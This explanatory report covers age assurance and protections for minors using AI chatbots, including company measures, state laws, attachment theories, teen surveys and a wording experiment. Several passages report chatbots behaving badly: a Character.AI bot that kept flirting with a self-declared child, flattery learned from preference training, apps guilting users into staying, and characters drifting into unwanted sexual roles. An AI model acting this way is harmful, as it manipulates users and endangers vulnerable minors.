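# Age checks and protections for minors who use AI chatbots

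## Companion chatbots, young users and the meaning of age assurance

A chatbot is a computer program that holds open-ended conversations in ordinary language. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, made such programs popular. *AI Chatbots* (2026), by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, cites a Pew survey that found about two thirds of American teenagers now use them. Some teenagers treat a chatbot as a friend or a romantic partner. Several young people have died by suicide after long exchanges with one, and bereaved families have sued the companies. In response, companies and legislatures have begun to set separate rules for minors, meaning people under 18. These rules are hard to apply because a chatbot service usually does not know how old its users are. The methods a service uses to find out are called age assurance.

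### What makes a chatbot a companion

Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Chatbots produce sympathetic replies through the same prediction, and JCOTS calls this sympathy "emulated empathy".

A companion chatbot is one that a company designs, or that a person uses, as a friend, partner or confidant over repeated conversations. Four features distinguish it from a program that answers a question and stops. It has a persona, a consistent character with a name and a manner of talking. Character.AI's owner markets it as "AI that feels alive", according to the Australian online safety regulator eSafety. Users build its characters themselves, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) mentions video-game heroes and an imitation of Elon Musk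 among them. A companion chatbot also has a memory, so if a girl mentions an exam on Monday, it may bring the exam up again on Tuesday. It replies warmly in the first person and talks about its own moods and experiences. JCOTS links this style to anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human feelings or intentions to things that are not human. Finally, it sends unprompted messages, such as asking how she is feeling or saying "I'll miss you" when she tries to log off.

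General assistants such as ChatGPT share these traits with products sold as companions. They write in the first person, many of them remember earlier sessions, and their developers train them to sound friendly. In a 2025 British survey that JCOTS cites, ChatGPT was the preferred "companion" of 13- to 17-year-olds. In another British study, only 5% of people who had turned to AI for emotional support had used a chatbot marketed for companionship. JCOTS also describes a six-month study in which participants who began with practical tasks often drifted into more intimate talk. The commission concludes that a policy distinction between "AI companions" and chatbots that people happen to use for company is not meaningful.

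Legislators have had trouble drawing the same line, and their definitions have widened quickly. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) counts a system as an AI companion only if it remembers past sessions and uses them to personalise the conversation, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, which gives the maker of a general assistant a fair argument for exemption. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) instead defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities. The system must give human-like responses and be able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that California's definition does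 not mention retained information, while New York's does. California also exempts productivity tools only if people use them for nothing else, so a general assistant that chats warmly and remembers its user seems to fit the definition.

By 2026 New York had largely dropped the distinction between companion chatbots and other chatbots. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers any generative AI system that can hold an ongoing conversation with a user. It exempts tools for a company's own staff, but it exempts systems sold for research or customer service only if they cannot respond on any other topic.

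### How a service can learn a user's age

*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by the kind of evidence each uses. The table follows this scheme and adds the age signal, a newer arrangement that California law has adopted.

| Method | How the service learns the age | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The user states an age or birth date, and nobody checks it. | A 12-year-old scrolls the birth year back to 1990 and clicks "continue". |
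| Age verification | A reliable record, such as an identity document, establishes the age. | A woman photographs her driving licence, then takes a selfie to show that the licence is hers. |
| Age estimation | Software estimates the age from a physical feature, usually the face. | A student looks into his phone's camera, and the software puts him at about 20. |
| Age inference | Software guesses the age from behaviour or account data. | An account falls silent during school hours and fills up with algebra homework at four o'clock. |
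| Parental consent | A parent approves or refuses access. | A boy tries to install a chatbot app, and a request appears on his mother's phone. |
| Age signal | The device or app store passes an age band to the app. | A father enters his daughter's birth date when he sets up her phone, and the apps she opens receive only a band such as 13 to 15. |

Sources disagree about whether the table's top row, a typed-in birth date, counts as age assurance. JCOTS includes it, while Lueks and colleagues leave it out because nothing enforces it. The word "assurance" fits the second view better, but most websites have long relied on a birth-date box, and it is the baseline for judging whether the burdens of every other method are justified.

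A user can prove her age without showing the chatbot company a document by logging in to her bank, which has already checked her documents and can confirm her age to the service. Lueks and colleagues rate both document checks and bank confirmation as giving high assurance, since both rely on the strength of the original document, and they rate age estimation from faces as low to medium. But some younger teenagers may have no identity document. German law, for example, requires an identity card only from the age of 16. Document checks are therefore much better at establishing that someone is an adult than at telling a 13-year-old from a 15-year-old, which matters wherever a law treats the two differently.

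Parental consent and age signals differ from the other methods because neither measures age. Consent leaves the decision to an adult, but the service still has to work out which accounts belong to children and whether the person who clicked "approve" is a parent. An age signal passes a result from one place to another, and Lueks and colleagues discuss such arrangements separately, as "architectures". If the child entered the birth date on the phone, the signal is still self-declaration.

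A 15-year-old who wants the adult version of a chatbot has a reason to claim to be 18, but few adults have a reason to claim to be 15. New York's 2026 act therefore lets an operator take users at their word only when they declare that they are minors. Awkwardly, this means adults have to prove that they are not children.

Services can combine methods, as OpenAI does. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that weighs how long an account has existed, the times of day its owner is active, patterns of use and the owner's stated age. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, or the company has too little information to be confident, ChatGPT applies extra restrictions, including limits on romantic role play and depictions of self-harm. An adult who is restricted by mistake can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an outside identity-checking firm.

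Every age check makes two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of minors it treats as adults, and its false flag rate is the share of adults it treats as minors. When the evidence is uncertain, a service can lower one rate mainly by raising the other, so restricting anyone whose age is in doubt means accepting more false flags to get fewer misses. Appeals correct only the false flags, because adults who are wrongly restricted will complain and take a selfie to verify their age, while a 14-year-old who passes for an adult has no reason to report it.

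### What a service can do once it knows

Knowing a user's age changes nothing unless the service acts on it. A service has roughly four possible responses, and the mildest is to do nothing. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes a test by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, of a Character.AI chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The reporter, an adult, told the chatbot that she was a child, and it kept flirting with her.

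A service can limit features for minors while leaving the chatbot itself mostly unchanged, for example by switching off memory or notifications or capping hours of use. In 2025, Meta announced controls that would let parents block particular AI characters, or all of them, and read summaries of the topics their children discuss with the company's AI.

A teen mode goes further than feature limits because it changes the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version in which the chatbot should not use romantic language, imply that it has feelings or encourage emotional dependence (reliance on it for comfort that is hard to stop and interferes with ordinary life). This version also includes break reminders and links to parents' accounts. The service places users in it if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the prediction model estimates that they are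 under 18. In practice, most teen modes combine feature limits with changes to replies.

The last response is to exclude minors. Character.AI, the best-known case, ended minors' open-ended chats with characters but still let them use its site, where it said it would build other things for them to do, such as making videos and stories. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing the company, called the move a "good first step" but complained that the company had not addressed what sudden removal might do to young users who had grown dependent, or the design features that make adults dependent too.

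Her second complaint suggests a way to avoid the problem. A service that gives every user the protected version doesn't need to know anyone's age. California's 2026 law allows this by requiring operators either to determine users' ages or to extend the children's protections to everybody. Adults would then lose features that some of them want, so companies that market their chatbots' warmth and long memory are unlikely to choose this option willingly.

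Most of these measures are very recent. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November and would be limited to two hours a day until then. eSafety dates the exclusion from 25 November. OpenAI announced the rollout of age prediction in ChatGPT on 20 January 2026 and introduced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, became law on 10 September, according to the legislative record kept by the nonprofit news organisation CalMatters (2026), and most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act on 28 October. It prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" in conversations with minors from 1 January 2027. In early December 2026, the companies' own measures were running, but the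 two newest laws had not yet taken effect.

### Three questions and the evidence for them

These measures rest on the assumption that minors need more protection from chatbots than adults do. It is not clear whether adolescents are more likely than adults to become attached to a chatbot and to be harmed by it. JCOTS found documented emotional harm in both groups but little scientific evidence about minors in particular. Surveys can show how many teenagers confide in a chatbot, but a link between heavy use and loneliness does not establish which came first, because lonely teenagers may be the ones who seek chatbots out. Experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots can separate cause from effect, but they usually last a few weeks at most and include only the sort of people who sign up. Lawsuits and case reports describe in detail what went wrong for one person, but not how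 often it happens. The products also keep changing, as JCOTS notes, so a careful study of a 2022 chatbot may describe a product that no longer exists.

European Commission guidelines, which Lueks and colleagues summarise, distinguish the accuracy of an age check from its reliability under real conditions and from its robustness, meaning its resistance to minors who try to get round it. A laboratory test that counts errors among cooperative volunteers of known age mainly measures accuracy. A teenager who uses an older brother's face to pass the check exposes a lack of robustness, and it takes evidence from services in actual use to show how common this is.

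The remaining question is what teen modes, exclusions and laws achieve, and what drawbacks they have. Company announcements and statutes are evidence of what companies intend or are required to do. Researchers find out what a 14-year-old actually sees by opening accounts that pose as minors and recording the replies. Whether young people are better off afterwards is harder to establish, because it takes data from before and after a change, and the oldest of these changes is barely a year old. Social media and pornography sites have a longer record with age checks (Germany has required them for pornography since 2002), and for some purposes their experience is the best available. It is a better guide to how people evade a check than to how they feel when it blocks them, because a teenager turned away from a pornography site does not lose someone she thought she was talking to every night.

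## Why adolescents might become attached to chatbots

Several theories try to explain why a teenager might grow fond of a chatbot, and they disagree about who is most at risk. The oldest concerns television. In 1956 the social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how audiences come to feel that they personally know the performers they watch. They called this a "para-social relationship", which feels mutual to the viewer although the performer does not know that the viewer exists. *Ghosting the Machine* (Banks, 2026) quotes their description of the encounter as "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer". The viewer can easily leave by switching off the set.

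### Bonds with celebrities

Such bonds are common at 14. Gleason, Theran and Newberg (2017), in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships in Early Adolescence*, surveyed 151 ninth-graders from a suburb in the north-eastern United States. Each student named a favourite celebrity of the same sex and said how they liked to think of that person. Of the 144 who answered the second question, 61.1% thought of the celebrity as a relationship partner, with about 28% imagining a friend or sibling and 33% an authority figure such as a parent, teacher or role model.

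The form probably pushed that figure up. Its printed options were sister or brother, best friend, parent, teacher, babysitter and "other", so a student who saw an actor simply as an actor had to write that in. The bonds were also mild, with students rating their emotional intensity at about 2 on a five-point scale. Most thought about or looked up their celebrity around once a week. The survey included no adults, so it cannot show that adolescents form these bonds more readily than adults do.

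Gleason and colleagues suggest that bonds with celebrities help adolescents work out an identity and become independent of their parents. More than half of the boys saw their celebrity as an authority figure, which would let a boy try out the kind of man he might become. Girls who imagined a relationship more often imagined a friendship, and a friend outside the family offers an attractive alternative to the company of parents. The psychologist Erik Erikson called such ties "secondary attachments" and considered them a safe place to experiment because the distant figure does not respond. A girl can imagine being best friends with her favourite actress, then drop the idea a month later without hurting anyone.

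In a British study, *The role of media figures in adolescent development*, Giles and Maltby (2004) questioned 191 people aged 11 to 16. Interest in celebrities was associated with emotional independence, closeness to friends and distance from parents, much as one would expect in normal adolescence. Intense personal interest in a celebrity, however, was associated with low levels of security and closeness. If attachment to chatbots follows the same pattern, many teenagers will chat with them casually without harm, while the few who become absorbed will often be those who already lack close relationships.

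### When the figure answers

A chatbot replies to what its user has just said, which a celebrity on television cannot do. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, add that its memory and persona give users a shared past with it and a particular character to relate to. They drew on 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had identified as probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. Nobody verified the ages, and people who post about their chatbots are unlikely to be typical users. Some posters felt guilty when a character seemed hurt by their absence, although they knew it was a program. Others wrote biographies of their characters and saved old chats so that they could restore the relationship when the chatbot's memory failed.

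Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a common training method, in which developers adjust a model towards the replies that people prefer. People like being told they are right, so the method can reward flattery. Unlike an actress on a poster, a chatbot can take a girl's side in a quarrel with her mother every night. This weakens Erikson's reason for thinking such bonds are safe, because a figure that talks back can steer the experiment. Some of the Reddit posters complained that characters had drifted into unwanted romantic or sexual roles.

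Researchers disagree about whether "parasocial" still describes a user's bond with a chatbot. Banks says that it does not, because Horton and Wohl used the term for a relationship in which only one side can act. A chatbot and its user take turns, each turn depends on the one before, and both shape where the conversation goes. Banks considers this reciprocal because, in Banks's view, reciprocity requires only that each side's moves depend on the other's. Banks answers the objection that users merely project feelings onto a machine by arguing that people do the same with their dogs, and nobody calls those relationships parasocial.

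*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) defends using the word "parasocial" for relationships with chatbots. It argues that the core of the idea is a person giving social standing to something they know does not reciprocate in kind, and that this remains true when a chatbot remembers and replies. Shu, Lai and He (2026), in *Human-AI attachment*, take a middle position and describe a one-way bond with direct interaction. Liu (2025), in *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?*, reviewed the research and found that studies tend to misconstrue the parasocial concept when they deal with reciprocity.

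Much of the disagreement is over the word "reciprocity". Banks's definition is so broad that a chess program would meet it, and the comparison with dogs is weak, since most owners have good reason to think their dog feels something for them. But Banks is right that the old concept leaves out what is new about chatbots, which is that the conversation really happens and can change what a teenager does the next morning. This is also a practical problem for researchers. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) points out that the existing questionnaires were designed for passive media. The scale that Gleason and colleagues used includes a question about whether a celebrity seems "like an old friend". A scale for chatbots would also need questions about whether the chatbot remembers last week's conversations and objects when the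 user says goodnight.

### The case for attachment theory

Attachment theory began with the British psychiatrist John Bowlby, who studied the bond between infants and the adults who care for them. It holds that people have an inborn system that sends them to a protective figure when they are frightened, tired or ill. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that it fits companion chatbots because their users show all four of its recognised signs:

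- They try to stay close. In one interview study, 14 users of Replika, a companion app, talked to it daily, and some kept it open while they worked.
- They suffer when they lose it. Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet.
- They turn to it for comfort in distress, which the theory calls a safe haven.
- They draw confidence from it to go out and do other things, which the theory calls a secure base. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for this sign is the most tentative.

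Unlike Horton and Wohl's account, attachment theory can explain why leaving a chatbot might hurt. De Freitas adds that chatbots appeal to the wish to look after others. An app that acts hurt when users log off gives them a reason to stay even when they don't need comfort themselves. De Freitas lists adolescents among those who may be especially susceptible, but most of the evidence comes from Replika users in general and does not compare age groups.

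Others think researchers use the word "attachment" far too freely. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) criticizes studies for inferring attachment from liking, trust or long hours of use. The paper is mainly about robots, but its test is easy to apply to chatbots. A girl who has failed an exam would count as attached to a chatbot only if she sought out that particular one, preferred it to another that was just as kind, and became more willing to face the world because of it. Heavy use doesn't show any of this, since a teenager may spend three hours a night with a character because the story is good.

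The theory has also failed a test with television viewers. People with an anxious attachment style, who fear rejection and seek constant reassurance, form unusually strong bonds with media figures. One explanation was that these figures provide the security they lack. In *An Attachment Perspective on Favorite Media Figures*, MacNeill and DiTommaso (2021) asked 200 adults in the United States and Canada to describe their favourite television figure. More anxious viewers tended to favour more apprehensive and tense figures (correlations of 0.33 and 0.27), so they seem to have chosen people like themselves rather than reassuring substitutes. The finding may not apply to chatbots, which can reassure their users. Researchers at Waseda University in Japan have since written a questionnaire about anxiety and avoidance towards AI, but it relies on self-reports, so it would not satisfy Khan and Blagrove.

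### Loneliness and the urge to see a mind

Anthropomorphism may explain how the bond starts. Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed in 2007 that people are more inclined to see a mind in a nonhuman thing when they lack company. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), which tested how a chatbot's wording affects adolescents and their parents, applies this idea, known as social motivation, to chatbots. The bond then comes partly from the user's wish for company and partly from the chatbot, which says "I care" and replies to what the user tells it. A lonely person may see a mind in a fairly plain chatbot, and someone who isn't lonely may still see a warm enough one as a friend.

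Kim and colleagues suspect that early adolescence strengthens both causes. Young adolescents are sensitive to trouble with friends and family, and they tend to know less about how AI works. Some adolescents under 15 describe chatbots as friends, similar to their human friends. Knowing more about AI may not be enough to protect them, though, since the Reddit posters who grieved for a character knew it was an AI.

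Social compensation is the related idea that people turn to technology to make up for missing or poor relationships. In this account, loneliness comes before the chatbot use. A boy with nobody to sit with at lunch might talk to a character in the evening because he has nobody else, and the chatbot may do him some good. Research on social media gives the idea some support, because lonelier people tend to use social media more.

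The social displacement explanation is that time with the technology replaces time with people, which makes the user lonelier. Nagata and colleagues think both processes may operate, with distress leading a teenager to a chatbot and heavy use then reducing her time with people who might have eased the distress. Whether this happens depends on what the chat replaces. A conversation at two in the morning takes time from sleep but probably not from friends. A teenager who sees her friends as often as before could still get less practice at disagreeing and making up if she stops bringing them her problems.

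De Freitas proposes another way the same loss could happen. A teenager who feels responsible for a needy chatbot may have less care left for her friends. If so, a chatbot that never pretended to suffer would do less damage, even if she talked to it for as long.

### The argument from adolescent development

Loneliness and human-like wording can affect people of any age, but according to the developmental argument, adolescents are more susceptible because of their age. Nagata and colleagues explain that the limbic regions, which are involved in emotion and reward, already react strongly in the teenage years, while the prefrontal networks that support self-control are still maturing. Adolescents also care a great deal about what their peers think. A chatbot that offers instant, dependable approval might therefore appeal more to a 14-year-old than to a 30-year-old, and the 14-year-old might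 find it harder to stop using.

Nagata and colleagues say only that this imbalance "may" increase susceptibility, and there are good reasons for caution. Each brain region takes part in many tasks, so researchers cannot tell what a person is feeling from activity in one region, and differences between brains are usually a poor guide to how people behave at home or at school. The imbalance is also an average, and many 14-year-olds control themselves better than many adults. In the celebrity survey, where respondents were nearly all the same age, 39% imagined no relationship at all.

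Sensitivity to peers could also either strengthen or weaken adolescents' attachment to chatbots. A girl may value a chatbot's praise less than a classmate's because it does nothing for her standing at school. Or she may prefer the chatbot for that reason, since it cannot laugh at her or tell her classmates what she said.

If chatbots harm teenagers more often than adults, this might be because more teenagers have recently developed a mental disorder, whatever their level of self-control. Nagata and colleagues report that about 62.5% of mental disorders begin before the age of 25, and that the most common age of onset is 14.5 years. If illness and isolation cause most of the harm, an age limit of 18 would restrict many teenagers who would have been fine and would not protect a lonely 19-year-old.

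### What the theories predict

Each of these accounts implies something that researchers could check:

- If age itself matters, adolescents will become more attached than adults who use the same chatbot for the same length of time. Slow-maturing self-control would probably put the peak in the middle teens. If poor understanding of AI is the cause, the youngest users should be the most attached.
- If compensation is at work, lonely teenagers will be the likeliest to use chatbots for company, and their loneliness will have begun before the use did. A finding that popular teenagers confide in chatbots just as often would count against it.
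- Anthropomorphism implies that the same advice will create more closeness when the chatbot gives it in warm, first-person language than when it uses a neutral tone. On Epley's account, the difference should be largest among people who lack company.
- Displacement means that teenagers who take up heavy use will afterwards spend less time with friends and family than similar teenagers who do not. If the hours come out of television, the theory fails.
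- A teenager who is attached in Bowlby's sense will go to one particular chatbot when she is upset, will not accept an equally friendly replacement, and will grieve if the company withdraws it. If she switches to a rival app within the week, she had a habit and not an attachment.

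## What surveys show about minors' chatbot use

In an American survey in spring 2025, 72% of teenagers said they had used an AI companion. In another that autumn, 64% said they ever used an AI chatbot of any kind. Companions are chatbots, so the first figure should be the smaller one. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the survey questions, since teenagers are unlikely to have abandoned chatbots over the summer and chance rarely produces an eight-point gap in samples of this size.

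### The main surveys

The lower figure comes from the Pew Research Center (2025), a polling organisation that takes no policy positions. The higher one comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), written for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions. The nonprofit's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers a wider range of ages. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online, included a survey of high-school students in its October 2025 report on AI in schools.

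| Survey | Fieldwork | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 30 April to 14 May 2025 | 1,060 Americans aged 13–17 | "How often do you interact with AI companions?" | 72% at least once; 52% a few times a month or more |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | Published October 2025 | About 1,000 American students in grades 9–12 | Whether they or someone they know had used AI for companionship or had a romantic relationship with it | 42% companionship; 19% romance |
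| Pew Research Center | 25 September to 9 October 2025 | 1,458 Americans aged 13–17 | Whether they ever use an AI chatbot, with ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai as examples | 64% yes |
| Common Sense Media | 18 to 26 March 2026 | 1,204 Americans aged 9–17 | "Have you ever used...?", with a list of types of AI | 67% chatbots |

Having used a chatbot does not mean using one often. In *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, Faverio and Sidoti (2025) report that about three in ten of the teenagers Pew surveyed used chatbots daily, and only 4% said they used one "almost constantly". Robb and Mann found that 13% of their respondents used AI companions daily. They counted 52% as "regular users", a group that includes anyone who talks to a companion a few times a month.

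Many children start using chatbots before their teens. In the 2026 survey, 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used one, compared with 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds. Children most often named ChatGPT as their main tool, although its minimum age is 13, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Common Sense Media notes that people can use ChatGPT without signing up, so a ten-year-old may not need to give a false birth date.

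Figures from other countries are harder to compare. Nagata, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Media Use and Psychosocial Health among Adolescent Boys and Young Men*, cite a British survey in which 87% of male internet users aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI in the past year. That is close to the 86% of American 9- to 17-year-olds who had used AI of some kind, but the British figure leaves out girls, includes men in their twenties, and covers image generators as well as chatbots.

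### What counts as a companion

Before asking their question, Robb and Mann showed teenagers a definition of companions as digital friends or characters, with Character.AI and Replika as examples. It added that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could also count. One of the listed activities was chatting "about your day, interests, or anything on your mind", so a teenager who had once told ChatGPT about a football match could reasonably have answered yes.

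The definition excluded homework helpers, but Robb and Mann acknowledge that some teenagers may have counted homework anyway, which would inflate the result. The teenagers' other answers suggest that many had something ordinary in mind. Asked how they used or viewed companions, 46% chose "a tool or program". A third reported some social use, such as practising conversations, role-playing, friendship or emotional support. Only 9% of all the teenagers described a companion as a friend or best friend.

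Common Sense Media called the use of companions "mainstream teen behavior" in its press release *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). This is a fair description of talking to chatbots, but the organisation's survey does not support it for friendship with them.

Counting only the users of companion apps would produce a much smaller number than the 72%. In Pew's survey, 9% of teenagers used Character.ai and 59% used ChatGPT. But this count would miss teenagers who confide in a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Neither the 72% nor the 9% measures companionship well. Surveys would measure it better by asking teenagers what they do with a chatbot, whatever its maker calls it.

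### Emotional support

The two surveys that disagreed about overall use found the same rate of use for emotional support. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the teenagers Pew surveyed had used chatbots to look for information or get help with schoolwork, 16% had held casual conversations with them and 12% had sought emotional support or advice. Robb and Mann also found that 12% used companions for emotional or mental health support.

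Other wordings produce higher figures. Nagata and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly one in five adolescents use publicly available AI tools for emotional support or mental health guidance. In the 2026 survey, 37% of the children who used AI, or about 32% of all the children, had discussed "your feelings or personal problems" with it. That phrase would cover asking how to apologise to a friend, which a child might not consider emotional support. Most of those who had discussed such things did so rarely, and 13% of AI users did so every week.

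When Common Sense Media asked children whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among children who often feel lonely, 14% chose a chatbot. *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (Vilcarino, 2026) describes a newer survey in which many young people sought a chatbot's guidance after confusing or harmful experiences online, including sexual ones. A teenager who asks a chatbot what to do about a threatening message may be in serious trouble but not report the exchange as emotional support in a survey.

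McClain and colleagues found that 21% of Black teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of White teenagers. The survey results do not show why these rates differ.

Adults are at least as likely as teenagers to use chatbots for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports a survey from February 2026, and JCOTS puts the figure at 14% for adults of all ages. The adults were surveyed about four months after the teenagers, by which time more people may have started using chatbots this way, and teenagers may be less willing to admit to it. Even so, the figures don't support the idea that minors are unusually likely to turn to chatbots for comfort. They don't show whether minors who do so become more attached or come to more harm than adults.

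### Romance

Romantic use is rarer still. Robb and Mann found that 8% of teenagers had used a companion for "romantic or flirtatious" interactions, which could mean anything from a nightly relationship to a single flirtatious joke.

Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship, or knows...* (2025) reports the Center for Democracy & Technology's figure of 19%. That is more than twice as high, but it includes students who only know someone who has had such a relationship. If one boy in a class talks to an AI girlfriend and five classmates know about it, six students can truthfully answer yes.

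If 4% of students have had such a relationship, and each student answers for herself and four friends, about 18% would say yes, assuming the relationships are spread at random (1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.18). The actual size of this inflation is unknown, because friends tend to share habits and students also pass on gossip about people they barely know. The 42% figure for companionship has the same weakness.

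### Loneliness, depression and anxiety

Children who use AI more tend to be lonelier. In the 2026 survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. The difference in happiness was smaller. On a scale from 0 to 10, daily users averaged 7.9 and children who never used AI averaged 8.5.

These comparisons cover AI of every kind, including the summaries above Google's search results, so they group children who talk to AI characters with children who use AI to check their algebra. The gap may also partly reflect age. Older teenagers use AI more, and if they are also lonelier than 9-year-olds, some of the gap would appear even if AI had no connection with loneliness.

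Some studies have found that the link between chatbot use and mental health differs by purpose. Nagata and colleagues review a study of young adults that linked using AI for social and emotional support to more depression and anxiety, and using it for learning and exploration to less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Emotional use was linked to loneliness among young men but not young women. Among Chinese college students, depression was associated with using chatbots for companionship but not for learning.

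This pattern makes it unlikely that time with a chatbot is harmful in itself, whatever the conversation is about. But it does not show that learning with AI protects students' mood, since students who are coping well may study more. Most people in these studies were also young adults, and findings about 20-year-old university students may not apply to 13-year-olds. Minors' use of AI for schoolwork also gives cause for concern. Common Sense Media found that 56% of children who struggle to concentrate on schoolwork used AI for it at least weekly, compared with 45% of other children.

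The 2026 survey gives some support to the idea of social compensation. Among AI users, 45% of those who felt lonely often or some of the time had discussed their feelings or problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. Children who found it hard to make friends were also more likely to have discussed their feelings or problems with AI. But the percentages imply that nearly half of the children who had done so hardly ever or never felt lonely, so loneliness cannot be the only motive.

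These findings don't establish whether loneliness leads teenagers to use chatbots or chatbot use makes them lonely. A boy who starts talking to a chatbot because he has moved to a new town and knows nobody would give the same survey answers as a girl who starts because she enjoys it and then stops seeing her friends, since both are lonely and use a chatbot daily. Depression might also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use, by keeping a teenager at home and making a chatbot appealing.

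Researchers cannot determine the order of events from answers given on a single day, even if they adjust for age, income or depression. Common Sense Media acknowledges this limitation in its own survey. To establish the order, researchers need to question the same teenagers more than once.

### How far to trust the answers

Surveys rely on what teenagers remember and are willing to admit. Robb and Mann warn that their respondents may have underreported behaviour they thought adults would disapprove of. Emotional use may be one example, since McClain and colleagues found that only 18% of parents would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot. Parents are a less reliable source than teenagers. In Pew's survey, 51% of parents thought their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did.

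Parents also decide whether their children take part. The pollsters for Pew and the 2026 survey keep panels of adults who regularly answer surveys, and they reach children through the parents on those panels. This is cheaper than finding teenagers directly and ensures parental consent. But it leaves out teenagers who do not live with a parent, and those who think a parent might read their answers may answer less candidly.

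Pew's pollster, Ipsos, invited 3,516 parents and got complete answers from 1,458 pairs of parent and teenager, a respectable 41%. The response rate falls to 1.2% if we count everyone who had earlier declined to join the panel or had left it. The equivalent rate for the 2026 survey is about 4%. Robb and Mann's main panel had a rate of 10.3%, but about a third of their respondents came from a separate panel of volunteers.

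A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate. Pollsters give more weight to underrepresented groups, such as poorer families or particular regions, so that the sample resembles the population. But weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured. If parents who get on badly with their children are less likely to take part, the sample will contain too few of the teenagers who might most want someone else to talk to. The published margins of error, about three or four percentage points, do not account for this kind of bias.

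Surveys of this size are also of little use for measuring rare harms. If one teenager in a thousand were seriously harmed through using a chatbot, Pew's sample would include one or two of them, and parents of a child in crisis might well have ignored the survey invitation.

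## Experiments on attachment and chatbot design

Researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots to test whether a warm chatbot makes them attached, which surveys cannot show. Nearly all experiments on chatbot companionship have used adults. The main experiment with minors was narrower and measured what 11- to 15-year-olds thought of a chatbot after reading its conversation with someone else.

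### Two replies to an upset student

Kim and colleagues recruited 284 pairs of parents and adolescents in the United States through an online platform of paid research volunteers. Everyone read two conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored the student's ideas for a school project. The researchers generated both with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and kept them to almost the same length (175 and 179 words).

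In the relational version, the chatbot speaks in the first person, sympathises and promises to be there, telling the student, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The transparent version is also kind, but it refers to itself in the third person and denies having emotions, saying, "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting". Both chatbots encourage the student to raise the problem with the group, and both students decide to try the next day.

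Among the 253 adolescents who chose one chatbot or liked both equally, 66.8% preferred the relational one for themselves, 13.8% preferred the transparent one and 19.4% liked both. Another 27 adolescents did not want to talk to either chatbot, and when they are included, about 60% chose the relational one. Parents, who chose for their child, were more cautious, with 53.4% preferring the relational chatbot and 28.8% the transparent one. Some parents wrote that children need reminding that AI has no real feelings, while those who imagined a lonely or anxious child tended to favour warmth.

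The adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

The largest differences are in closeness and human-likeness, as the theory of anthropomorphism predicts when a chatbot gives similar advice in warmer words. But the conversations were not perfectly matched. The student says "Today was awful" in the relational version and "Today wasn't good" in the other, so some readers may have reacted to a more upset student as well as to a warmer chatbot.

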